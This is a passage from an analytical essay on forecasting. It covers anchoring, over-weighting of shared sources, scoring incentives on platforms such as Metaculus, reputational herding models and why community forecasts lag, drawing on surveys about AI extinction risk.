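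The mistake matters more when the advice comes from a crowd. The average of forty independent people, each as reliable as Priya, should get a weight of 40/41, or about 98%. Mannes (2009) found that people give larger groups more weight, but not nearly enough. Arguments don't always help either. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says he saw little convergence between experts and skilled forecasters after months of debate in a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

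Oddly, the wheel's 36% is higher than the adviser's 30%, even though the wheel's number was worthless and the adviser's was useful. Timing may explain much of this. Participants in the advice experiments had already committed to an estimate, which could itself act as an anchor, while participants who saw the wheel had not yet made one. A community forecast should therefore influence people more if they see it before working out their own answer.

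### How cautious people can still overcount a source

Someone who gives too little weight to each adviser can still give too much to a source the advisers share. Suppose Priya reads a newsletter, listens to a podcast and checks a forecasting platform, and gives each a weight of 20%. If the three were independent and each as good as she is, each should get 25%, so she would be giving them slightly too little. But if all three took their number from the same report, that report gets 60% when it should get 50%.

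The same thing can happen to a group even when each member sees the source only once. Say that ten analysts each make their own estimate of next year's oil demand, with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$. They all then see one published estimate that is just as reliable, and each gives it a weight of 30%. Each analyst's error variance falls to $0.58\sigma^2$, so everyone has become more accurate. The group's average, however, is now 70% the average of their own estimates and 30% the published one. The variance of its error is

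$$\frac{0.7^2\sigma^2}{10} + 0.3^2\sigma^2 = 0.139\sigma^2 .$$

If nobody had seen the published estimate, the variance of the group's average would have been $0.1\sigma^2$. Properly combining all eleven estimates would give the published one a weight of 1/11, or 9%, but the group gave it more than three times as much. As a result, the average of the ten forecasts is only as accurate as the average of about seven independent ones. Adding more analysts barely helps, because the published estimate's error is in every answer, and even a thousand analysts would be equivalent to only about eleven independent forecasts.

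If each analyst had instead given the published number a weight of 50%, which is best for their own accuracy, their ten forecasts would be worth fewer than four independent ones. Reluctance to take advice therefore makes individuals less accurate but partly protects the group. The damage would be smaller if the published number were itself based on many independent forecasts.

### Anchoring among professional forecasters

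Northcraft and Neale (1987) gave estate agents and business students different asking prices for a house, then had them inspect it and estimate its value. The agents' estimates moved by 41% of the difference between the asking prices and the students' by 48%, yet the agents denied having used the asking price. Real asking prices do carry information, so part of this influence may have been reasonable.

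*Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, by Campbell and Sharpe (2009), looks for anchoring in forecasts that professionals made as part of their jobs. Each month, a company called Money Market Services asked them to predict figures that the US government and others were about to publish, such as retail sales. Campbell and Sharpe suspected that the average forecast stayed too close to the previous month's figure. They wrote the forecast $F$ as

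$$F = \lambda E + (1-\lambda)A ,$$

where $E$ is the best available prediction, $A$ is the previous figure and $1-\lambda$ is the weight on the anchor. Nobody can observe $E$ directly. But if the equation holds, the published figure should on average miss the forecast by

$$E - F = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,(F - A).$$

If forecasters anchor on past figures, then when they predict a rise, the actual rise should tend to be bigger. For consumer confidence, Campbell and Sharpe found that it was 71% bigger, which implies that forecasters gave last month's figure a weight of about 40%. If confidence was at 100 last month and the evidence pointed to 110, the average forecast would be about 106. For retail sales the weight was about 20%. Campbell and Sharpe tried both last month's figure and the average of the last three months as the anchor, and in eight of the ten series the better-fitting version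 showed a statistically significant effect. Leaving out months that followed unusually large changes made little difference.

Bond traders seem to have known about this bias. When a figure differed from the forecast, Treasury yields reacted within minutes, but only to the part of the difference that the equation didn't predict. Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, also found that economic forecasts were anchored to past figures, but concluded that stock investors didn't recognize the bias.

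Unlike a spin of a wheel, last month's figure is useful information, and Campbell and Sharpe warn that the forecasters may have had their own reasons to stay near it. Averaging could also be responsible, since a panel's mean forecast can move too little even when every member uses their own information well. Averaging could account for much of the result for consumer confidence, where last month's level is a sensible starting point. It fits retail sales less well, because growth in retail sales tended to reverse from one month to the next, which gave forecasters good reason to move away from last month's figure.

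### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest effect of this kind in forecasts about AI comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament and described in its report *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). In the survey, 912 college graduates estimated the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both numbers were between the estimates of the tournament's experts (6% and 3%) and those of its superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions (1% and 0.38%).

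The institute then went back to people from the same sample and gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
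| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The most obvious explanation is anchoring on the rare examples. Respondents weren't copying a forecast, because none of the examples was a community forecast or anyone's forecast of extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been anchored, or they may have used the lowest option to mean "extremely unlikely".

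The format could also matter. A chance of 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, which few people would think of typing into a box that asks for a percentage. People also tend to see percentages used for ordinary uncertainties like elections, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. But *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using "1 in X" for comparisons, because some readers take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A very worried respondent who made that mistake would have entered a very large X.

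The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its two surveys can't separate these explanations. Separating them would take four groups, with each format tried with and without the examples. The reaction to the shortened list suggests that the examples had at least some influence.

The examples may also have helped. Karger suspects that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000 until they see some comparisons. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed this to 1 in 70,000, close to the answer Karger gave, about 1 in 50,000. Percentages, on the other hand, can lead people to guess too high. If the true probability is near zero, mistakes have much more room to go up than down, and *Recalibrating probabilistic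 forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes how this pushes estimates of unlikely events towards 50%. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

Even surveys that use percentages produce different figures. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100 among Americans, although the most common single answer was about 1%. Many members of the public probably have no number in mind until someone asks for one, and their answer then depends heavily on how the question is asked.

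Experts may be less affected. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement of the report, expected this because most of the experts had thought about the risks before the tournament. By September 2024 the institute hadn't tried the second method on them. Another commenter pointed out that the effect was so large that it could be far weaker in experts and still matter. If it were a thousand times smaller, their 3% estimate for AI would become 1 in 20,000.

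## Do scores and reputations reward staying near the crowd?

Anchoring and double counting are mistakes that people would want to stop making if they noticed them. But forecasters may also stay near the crowd on purpose, because a platform awards points for it or an unusual forecast could damage their reputation. Other rewards push them away from the crowd.

### Why copying an average earns points

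Forecasting platforms often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1, No counts as 0, and lower scores are better. To adjust for question difficulty, some platforms use a relative Brier score, which subtracts the average score of the other forecasters on the same question. Anyone who skips the question gets zero.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that under this rule, someone who knows nothing about a question should still enter the average of the existing forecasts. If Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, as in Metaculus's example, a newcomer who knows nothing about the question should enter their mean, 53.3%.

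| | Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Bailey | 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Cedar | 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| Average of the three scores | | 0.280 | 0.347 |
| Jo | 53.3% | 0.218 | 0.284 |
| Jo's advantage | | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Jo beats the average score by 0.062 whichever way the question resolves. This margin equals the variance of the three forecasts, the same advantage that a crowd's average has over its average member.

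Research would improve Jo's score less than copying does. Suppose Jo spent an evening on the question and learned that the true probability is 63.3%. Forecasting that number would improve Jo's expected score by $0.1^2 = 0.01$, a sixth of the gain from copying, which took a few seconds. But the gain from copying shrinks as more people do it. If three more people had already copied the mean, the variance of the forecasts would be half as large, and Jo's advantage would fall to 0.031.

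The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. People may still copy the crowd, because someone who knows nothing about a question has good reason to believe the average forecast. That person is following the crowd without herding, but the copied forecast adds no new evidence.

In 2021 Metaculus ranked its members by points that rewarded forecasting on many questions. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 forecaster, thought a new member could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question. They didn't test this, but they did find that at least one member of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast.

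Sempere and Lawsen argue that copying also makes the community forecast slow to respond to news. People who copy to save effort probably don't come back to update, so their forecasts are likely to become stale. If 60 out of 100 forecasters copied a median of 40% and never updated, an unweighted median would stay at 40% even if the other 40 all moved to 70%. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. Sempere and Lawsen also doubt that many people would enjoy copying for long, and they think newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly may improve the crowd's forecast.

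### Did Metaculus's newer scores remove the incentive?

In late 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, so a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns nothing. A forecast of 80% gains 68 points if the answer is Yes and loses 132 if it is No. If the community forecast is 80% and is accurate, someone who copies it gains 28 points on average. The Baseline leaderboard adds up these points over all questions, according to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, so a forecaster can build up a high total by copying the community on many questions.

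The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. If Jo gave probability $p$ to what actually happened and the $n$ other forecasters gave it $p_1, \dots, p_n$, Jo's score is

$$100\left(\ln p - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Copying the mean of 80%, 60% and 20% earns a Peer score of about 15 points whichever way the question resolves. Copying a median is riskier. If three people forecast 90%, 90% and 10%, copying the median earns 73 points after a Yes and loses 73 after a No. But Metaculus's community forecast, which is a median, does well over many questions. Metaculus reported in 2025 that the community forecast's average Peer score was 12.9, where the average for all forecasters is zero by definition, and that it had ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

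An older tournament score, the Relative score, rewarded copying less. It compared each forecast with the median of the others, so a copier scored about zero. Because the community forecast is hard to beat, most people scored below zero, and Metaculus says many found this demoralising. It replaced the Relative score with the Peer score, which it thanked Sempere for suggesting. The new scores were more encouraging, but copying the crowd could again earn a positive score.

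When a user asked whether people could collect endless Baseline points by copying the community forecast, Metaculus staff agreed that always copying it would earn a high score. They said that hiding the forecast at first reduced the problem somewhat, and that they were monitoring it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* also says that copying could earn "decent scores". At the time of the change, most questions hid the community forecast for only two or three days. Waiting for it to appear does a regular forecaster little harm on the Peer leaderboard, which now divides people's total scores by how long their forecasts were standing.

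Forecasters still have an incentive to copy the community forecast on ordinary questions. Tournaments weaken it by making prizes proportional to the square of total score, so a copier with half the winner's points gets a quarter of the winner's prize. Scores that count only the forecasts standing when Metaculus reveals the community forecast remove the incentive, because nobody has seen the community forecast before then.

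### How reputation can reward agreement

Many professional forecasters have no official score, and their employers and clients judge for themselves who seems well informed. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue that managers who care about how they are judged may copy one another's investments and ignore their own useful information.

In their model, smart managers receive informative signals and the others receive noise. Managers don't know which kind they are. Smart managers' signals tend to agree even when the signals are wrong, so a manager who agrees with other managers looks smart.

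Suppose half of all managers are smart. The smart ones all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the others' signals are coin tosses. Two managers announce forecasts one after the other, and their employer assumes both reported their signals honestly. Once the outcome is known, the employer can calculate the probability that the second manager is smart.

| Second manager's forecast | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
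|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong alone damages a manager's reputation far more than being wrong with others, and being right alone is also less impressive than being right with others. If both outcomes were equally likely at first, a second manager whose signal contradicts the first manager's forecast still thinks they are equally likely. Agreeing with the first manager then leads to an average reputation of about 56%, compared with 33% for disagreeing, so the second manager copies the forecast.

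Scharfstein and Stein believed that this result required smart managers' signals to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the correlation is unnecessary except in the special case that Scharfstein and Stein had assumed. Suppose Yes starts with a 55% chance, the first manager says Yes, and the second manager gets an equally reliable No signal. The two signals cancel, as in Banerjee's restaurant example, leaving Yes at 55%. The second manager then says Yes because that answer is more likely to turn out right and make the manager look smart. A manager who only wanted to be right would also say Yes, so the choice alone doesn't show whether reputation was the reason.

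Reputation can draw a forecaster towards the conventional view even when there are no other forecasters to copy. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains why. Suppose public information points to economic growth of 2%, while Nadia's own research points to 4%. The two are equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 3%. If she publishes it, clients who expect honesty can infer that her research pointed to 4%, and they will later judge her by how close that was to actual growth. Nadia expects growth of 3%, so she would prefer clients to think her research had pointed to 3%. She therefore publishes 2.5%, which is what an honest forecaster with that research result would have published.

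This only works on clients who take her forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if clients understand her incentives, the forecasts end up less informative instead of biased. In one possible equilibrium, Nadia reveals only whether her own estimate is above or below the public one. If both estimates have a typical error of one percentage point, her forecast is always about 2.6% or about 1.4%.

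The incentive to move a forecast towards the public estimate also disappears as public information becomes very weak. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of reputational incentives, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. Forecasters who know they are unusually good have a reason to exaggerate their difference from the public estimate, because talented people's honest forecasts tend to be further from it.

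### Why prizes for the winner push people apart

If only the most accurate forecaster wins, Nadia has to consider her rivals' forecasts. Many will be close to 2%, so if growth is near 2%, she will probably share the prize or lose it. If growth is 4%, few others will be right. Forecasting slightly above her honest estimate of 3% barely lowers her chance of being right but noticeably reduces the competition.

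For a contest with very many entrants, Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate how far everyone goes. Let $\tau_x$ be the precision of each person's private information and $\tau_y$ the precision of the public information, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The weight on private information is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau_x^2 + 4\tau_x\tau_y} - \tau_x}{2\tau_y},$$

compared with $\tau_x/(\tau_x+\tau_y)$ in an honest forecast. When the two kinds of information are equally precise, the weight rises from 50% to 62%, and Nadia forecasts 3.24%. This is anti-herding, because she exaggerates her difference from the crowd.

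Sempere and Lawsen found the same incentive in simulated tournaments. With five questions and about 30 other players, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once a tournament had about ten questions.

In a simulation of 10,000 tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions, the players most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled players who answered honestly did worse than some unskilled players, whose large errors were occasionally lucky.

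Publicity has a similar effect, because people can advertise the contests they won and keep quiet about the others. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite studies in which forecast errors fit exaggeration better than shading towards the public estimate.

### A model of forecasters who want to agree

Jia, Keppo and Satopää (2023), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, study forecasters who want to be close to each other as well as to the truth. Each forecaster minimises

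$$(1-r)\times\text{expected error} + r\times\text{expected distance from others' forecasts}.$$

The number $r$ measures the strength of herding. If it is 0, forecasters care only about accuracy, and if it is 1, they repeat the public information. The model doesn't include their reasons for wanting to agree, which might be to protect their careers or to respond to pressure from colleagues.

Nadia's colleagues have all seen the public estimate, so moving towards it will on average bring her closer to them. If her private estimate is $x$ and the public one is $y$, her central forecast is

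$$\frac{(1-r)\tau_x\,x + \tau_y\,y}{(1-r)\tau_x + \tau_y}.$$

In effect, Nadia treats her own research as less precise than it is. The economists Morris and Shin derived this formula in 2002 for single-number forecasts. Jia and colleagues extend the model to forecasts that also state how uncertain the forecaster is. They measure the distance between Nadia's forecast and a colleague's by how much worse hers would score than the colleague's if the colleague's were correct. A narrow range around her own estimate could leave out values that her colleagues consider likely, so she also has a reason to state a wider range than the one she believes.

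The different incentives lead Nadia to different forecasts, although her evidence is always the same.

| What Nadia wants | Weight on her own research | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 50% | 3.0% |
| To impress clients who expect honesty | 25% | 2.5% |
| To win a large winner-take-all contest | 62% | 3.2% |
| To be accurate and agree with others, $r = 0.19$ | 45% | 2.9% |
| To be accurate and agree with others, $r = 0.75$ | 20% | 2.4% |

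The value of 0.19 is the average that Jia and colleagues estimated from surveys of economic forecasters by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It would change Nadia's forecast only slightly, raising the standard deviation she states from 0.71 to 0.79 percentage points. With $r = 0.75$, the standard deviation would be 1.0.

Even this modest amount of herding is uncertain. In the model, honest forecasters all state the same uncertainty, while herding forecasters state more if their own information is far from the public estimate. The estimate of $r$ relies partly on this pattern, but the pattern could also appear without herding, because people whose research contradicts the public estimate may honestly be less sure of their conclusions. In slides on the same model, Satopää, Jia and Keppo compare how well it and a version without herding predict forecasts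 left out of the data. The herding version did better in 45% of the 471 European cases and 57% of the 232 American ones, although its overall fit was better in both surveys.

### When publishing more information hurts

Morris and Shin found that publishing information can make forecasts less accurate. Suppose forecasters' private estimates have a typical error of one percentage point, so their average squared error is 1 when they rely on those estimates alone. Someone then publishes an estimate with a typical error of two points. Forecasters who care only about accuracy give it a weight of 20%, which lowers their average squared error to 0.8. Forecasters who care three times as much about matching each other as about accuracy ($r = 0.75$) give it a weight of 50%, which raises their average squared error to 1.25.

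From the formula for the central forecast, publishing an estimate where there was none before makes individual forecasters less accurate only if

$$\tau_y < (2r-1)\,\tau_x.$$

In this model, publishing an estimate hurts individual accuracy only if herding is strong and the estimate is poor compared with what forecasters already know. If $r$ is below one half, as with the economists' average of 0.19, it never does. Publishing can still make the average of a large group less accurate, as with the ten oil analysts who all saw the same estimate.

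In Jia and colleagues' results, the harm to individuals disappears when forecasters state their uncertainty and the score accounts for it. Forecasters who herd strongly around poor public information state very wide ranges. Better public information lets them narrow those ranges, which improves their scores even when their central estimates get worse. Jia and colleagues proved this for several cases, including very strong herding, and their simulations suggest it holds more generally.

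### Forecasts that nobody will score

If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score forecasts, so a question about extinction can only be scored if the answer is No. A forecaster who only wanted points should therefore enter a probability as close to zero as the platform allows. A less extreme catastrophe could be scored, but perhaps only decades later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a successful forecaster who expected to gain many points if a question resolved Yes, and expected not to care about the score by the time it could resolve No, about five years later.

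Most people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe do so in an article or interview rather than a tournament, so they earn no points for copying the average and can't win a prize for being closest. Reputation still matters, but readers have to judge these forecasts without knowing the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss two earlier models of this situation, which lead to opposite conclusions.

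In a 1996 model by Brandenburger and Polak, stock market investors judge a manager's decision before anyone knows how it will turn out, so the manager has an incentive to do what investors already consider sensible. Similarly, a researcher who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 60% could seem careless to colleagues who put it at around 10%, while one who says 10% might seem complacent to people who think 60% is reasonable. This incentive could make forecasts within each group more alike while keeping the two groups' forecasts apart.

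In the other 1996 model, by Prendergast and Stole, the audience never observes the true state of the world. Managers exaggerate because able people's opinions differ more from the conventional view, so an extreme opinion can look like a sign of ability. Someone who says 95%, or one in a million, may seem to know something others don't. The chance of being wrong limits how far people exaggerate in a contest, but not when nobody can check the forecast.

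Some people also want their forecast to change what others do. A campaigner for strict regulation might prefer a high number, and a company selling AI might prefer a low one. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes this kind of bias in its model, alongside reputation and competition.

These rewards don't necessarily determine what people say. Many people who publish such a probability want it to be right because they use it to choose a career or decide what to work on. In Jia and colleagues' model, they would have a low $r$ even though nobody rewards them for accuracy. But we can't infer a low $r$ from their published numbers. Jia and colleagues prove that without stated uncertainty, even a very large set of forecasts fits infinitely many combinations of herding and information. A hundred researchers who all say 10% might be copying each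 other or relying on the same good evidence.

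## How does copying make a group's forecast slow and then push it one way?

Whatever makes people stay near a published forecast, a short equation describes what happens to the forecast afterwards.

### A model of copying

Suppose a platform asks whether an airline will file for bankruptcy this year. Let $B(t)$ be the best estimate from all the evidence available in week $t$, and $C(t)$ the community forecast at the end of that week. Each week every member looks at last week's community forecast and enters a new forecast that mixes it with the evidence. The copying weight, $w$, is the share that comes from the community forecast. The new community forecast is then

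$$C(t) = w\,C(t-1) + (1-w)\,B(t).$$

The community forecast always matches the evidence if $w$ is 0 and never moves if $w$ is 1. In an example with $w = 0.8$, both the evidence and the community forecast have been at 10% for months. Then the airline misses a debt payment, which raises $B$ to 30%, and nothing else happens. In the first week, the members enter $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 30 = 14\%$.

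| Week | Evidence supports | Community forecast | Revision | Gap still to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.0% | | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 14.0% | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 17.2% | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 19.8% | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 21.8% | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 30% | 23.4% | 1.6 | 6.6 |

After ten weeks the forecast is still two points short. Someone who sees only the chart might think the airline's trouble is getting worse every week, although there has been no news since the missed payment.

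The latest revision shows how far the forecast still has to go. Subtracting $C(t-1)$ from both sides of the equation shows that the revision is $(1-w)\,[B(t) - C(t-1)]$. The gap that remains afterwards is $w\,[B(t) - C(t-1)]$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$B(t) - C(t) = \frac{w}{1-w}\,[C(t) - C(t-1)].$$

With $w = 0.8$ the factor is 4, so a rise of 4 points means that another 16 will follow. Anyone who knew $w$ could work out $B$ from two successive community forecasts.

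To see how successive revisions are related, write the equation for two neighbouring weeks and subtract. With $\Delta$ for the change since the previous week,

$$\Delta C(t) = w\,\Delta C(t-1) + (1-w)\,\Delta B(t).$$

$B$ is a single best estimate from all the evidence, so the martingale rule applies to it and nobody can predict $\Delta B(t)$ from earlier revisions. Each revision of the community forecast is therefore $w$ times the previous one plus an unpredictable term. If news is about equally big in every period, the correlation between successive revisions is $w$. For revisions two weeks apart it is $w^2$, or 0.64 in the example. Both correlations would be zero for a forecast that obeyed the martingale rule.

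A lagging forecast can even move the wrong way. Suppose that in week 3 a new lender offers to help the airline and $B$ falls from 30% to 25%. Despite the good news, the community forecast of bankruptcy rises from 17.2% to 18.8%. If the evidence instead worsens by one point every week, the community forecast settles four points behind. When the bad news stops, the forecast rises by about four more points.

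Copying also makes a forecast look stable. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared revisions. By that measure, the slow climb has only a ninth as much movement as a single jump from 10% to 30%. For any copying weight $w$, the ratio is $(1-w)/(1+w)$.

The value of $w$ depends on how often people revise. If the airline's forecasters revised daily with a copying weight of 0.8, only 21% of the gap would remain after a week, since $0.8^7 = 0.21$. The drift would be visible on a daily chart, but on a monthly chart the forecast would seem to respond at once.

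### Trusting the crowd without slowing it down

A forecaster can give the crowd a lot of weight without slowing it down. Tomás has studied the airline by himself. Before the missed payment, he put the chance of bankruptcy at 20%, while the community forecast was 10%. He trusts the community four times as much as himself. The missed payment multiplies the odds by about 3.9, which would take the community from 10% to 30% and Tomás from 20% to 49%.

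If Tomás mixes his new 49% with the 10% on the screen, he gets $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 49 = 18\%$. But the 10% dates from before the missed payment, so it doesn't take the payment into account. He should first update the 10% to what a well-informed crowd would now believe, which is 30%, and then mix that with his 49% to get 34%. The crowd gets the same 80% weight in both calculations, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from using an out-of-date number.

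This is easy on the first day and harder later. By week 4 the screen shows 22%, and a newcomer may not know how much of the missed payment is already in that figure. If she assumes that none of it is and applies the news in full, she goes to 52%, which counts most of it twice. If she assumes that all of it is, she stays at 22%. Her uncertainty is a good reason to move slowly, and if everyone does the same, the forecast moves gradually in one direction.

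A wish to agree with others can have the same effect. Keppo and Satopää (2024), in *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data*, model forecasters with this wish who track a quantity that changes over time. From surveys of share price forecasts, they estimate that forecasters put 37% of their effort into making their forecasts similar. The figure fell substantially during the 2007–2008 financial crisis and rose again afterwards.

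Such a preference determines the copying weight $w$. Suppose members minimise a weighted sum of their squared distances from $B(t)$, with weight $1-r$, and from last week's community forecast $C(t-1)$, with weight $r$. Their best choice is $(1-r)B(t) + r\,C(t-1)$, so $w$ equals $r$. With $r = 0.37$, the airline forecast would move to 22.6%, 27.3% and 29.0% over three weeks, and the drift would then be nearly over.

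However, the forecasters in Keppo and Satopää's model want to be close to each other's forecasts, not to an old published number, so the 37% is not an estimate of $w$. If all the airline's forecasters knew about the missed payment, and knew that the others knew, they could all move to 30% on the same day and still agree. Wanting to agree slows a group down when people use last week's number to guess what the others will say this week.

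### Old forecasts produce the same drift

Now suppose that nobody copies. Each week a random 20% of members come back and enter $B(t)$, and the other 80% leave their old forecasts in place. Since the people who stay away are a random sample, their average is the same as last week's community forecast. If the platform publishes a plain average, it will be

$$C(t) = 0.8\,C(t-1) + 0.2\,B(t),$$

the same equation as before, with the same 14%, 17.2% and 19.8%. Economists call this sticky information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko trace it to a model by Mankiw and Reis from 2002, in which it costs people something to gather and process information, so they do it only now and then.

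Most crowds probably have both problems. If a share $s$ of members stay away each week and the rest use a copying weight of $w$, then the total weight on last week's number is

$$1 - (1-s)(1-w).$$

| Members who stay away | Copying weight of those who return | Total weight on last week's number |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% |

All three crowds publish identical averages, so a reader would need other data to tell them apart, such as a record of how many people had returned.

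The match is exact for averages but not for medians. If everyone with the same information gave the same forecast, the median of the crowd with old forecasts would stay at 10% for three weeks, while more than half of its members had yet to return, and then jump to 30% in the fourth, whereas the copiers' median would climb gradually. But people's opinions vary, which makes this difference harder to see. If forecasts vary around 10% and 30% with a standard deviation of ten points, the first five weekly medians of the crowd with old forecasts are 12.9%, 16.2%, 19.7%, 22.5% and 24.5%. Nobody could reliably distinguish this path from the copiers' on a chart.

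Whether a slow group drifts also depends on who returns. If the same keen 20% come back every week and the others never do, the average goes to 14% and stays there until new people join or the platform removes the old forecasts.

### Careful forecasters can lag as a group

Ann and Ben's coins showed that an average can lag without any copying or old forecasts. The same thing happens in what economists call noisy-information models. Suppose the underlying rate of inflation changes a little each month, and each member of a panel gets a different, unreliable reading of it. The sensible response is to move part of the way from the old forecast towards the new reading. If $F_i$ is member $i$'s forecast, $s_i$ the reading and $G$ the fraction of the distance the member moves, then

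$$F_i(t) = F_i(t-1) + G\,[s_i(t) - F_i(t-1)].$$

The best value of $G$ is 20% when the typical error in a reading is about four and a half times the typical monthly change in the underlying rate.

Everyone starts with a forecast of 2%, and then the underlying rate rises to 4%. Omar gets a reading of 7% and raises his forecast to 3%. Lena gets a reading of 1% and lowers hers to 1.8%. Across a large panel, the errors in the readings cancel, so the average reading is 4% and the average forecast moves a fifth of the way from 2% to 4%. If the rate stays at 4%, successive updates take the average forecast to 2.4%, 2.7%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.3%. The average drifts as it did in the airline example, but on a different scale and with $1-G$ in place of the copying weight.

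Omar has made no mistake. When he raises his forecast, he has probably moved too little if the underlying rate really rose, and he has moved too far if his reading was too high. With the right $G$ these two possibilities balance, so his revision doesn't help to predict his error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko stress that only the panel's average has a predictable error.

Their test uses the latest revision to the average forecast to predict that forecast's remaining error. Shintani and Ueda (2021) note that the test can't distinguish sticky information from noisy information. It also can't distinguish either one from copying, which produces the same relationship between revision and error.

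A slow average can also come from individuals who over-react. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that professional forecasters typically react too strongly to their own news while their consensus reacts too weakly. If members of the inflation panel moved 30% of the way towards their readings when they should move 20%, each would be over-reacting, but the average would still rise only to 2.6%.

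Omar's forecast would be better if he knew how his colleagues had revised theirs. If they had raised their forecasts on average, he would know that the high reading wasn't just his bad luck. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* finds in surveys of economists that other people's past revisions help to predict a forecaster's error. It attributes this pattern to information scattered among the forecasters.

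A visible community forecast should therefore reduce this kind of lag. Omar could see the average go from 2.0% to 2.4%, and if he knew that everyone moves a fifth of the way, he could work out that the underlying rate was 4%. Publishing the average can speed up a group whose knowledge is scattered if its members learn from how the average moves, but it slows the group down if they simply average it into their own forecasts.

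Scattered information also explains a slow forecast better on some questions than on others. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that an average gives the right weight to information that everybody has and too little to information that only some have. A fact known to one forecaster in a hundred affects only one forecast in a hundred, and the average moves again when that fact becomes public. But everyone following the airline can read about the missed payment on the same day. If the community forecast still takes months to respond, copying and old forecasts are more likely causes.

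### Why noise can hide the drift

A published forecast also moves randomly. Alex, Bailey and Cedar showed that a community forecast can move by ten points because one person joined or left. A random rise one week tends to disappear the next, so noise makes successive revisions go in opposite directions. This can cancel out the effect of copying, which makes them go in the same direction.

Let $k$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance that the revisions would have without it. If nobody copies the noise, the correlation between successive revisions is

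$$\frac{w - k}{1 + 2k}.$$

| Noise variance relative to revisions ($k$) | Correlation of successive revisions when $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.36 |

In the third row, an analyst would find no correlation and might conclude that the forecast responds to news immediately, although it closes only a fifth of the gap each week. One way to avoid this mistake is to compare revisions two weeks apart. These still tend to move in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.25, because this noise affects only the correlation between neighbouring revisions.

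Copying also makes noise last longer. Suppose the published forecast rises five points by chance, and members then give it 80% of the weight in their own forecasts. The next week it is still four points too high, then 3.2, then 2.6. The forecast drifts down for weeks even though there was no news to catch up with.

### How much Metaculus's weights help

Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. It numbers its members' latest forecasts from 1 for the oldest to $N$ for the newest, and gives forecast $n$ a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. The community forecast is the weighted median, the point where the forecasts below it carry as much total weight as those above it.

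With 100 forecasts, the oldest has a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and the newest has $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. The weights add up to about 408,000, and the newest ten forecasts account for 177,000 of that, or 43%.

| Newest forecasts, out of 100 | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43% |
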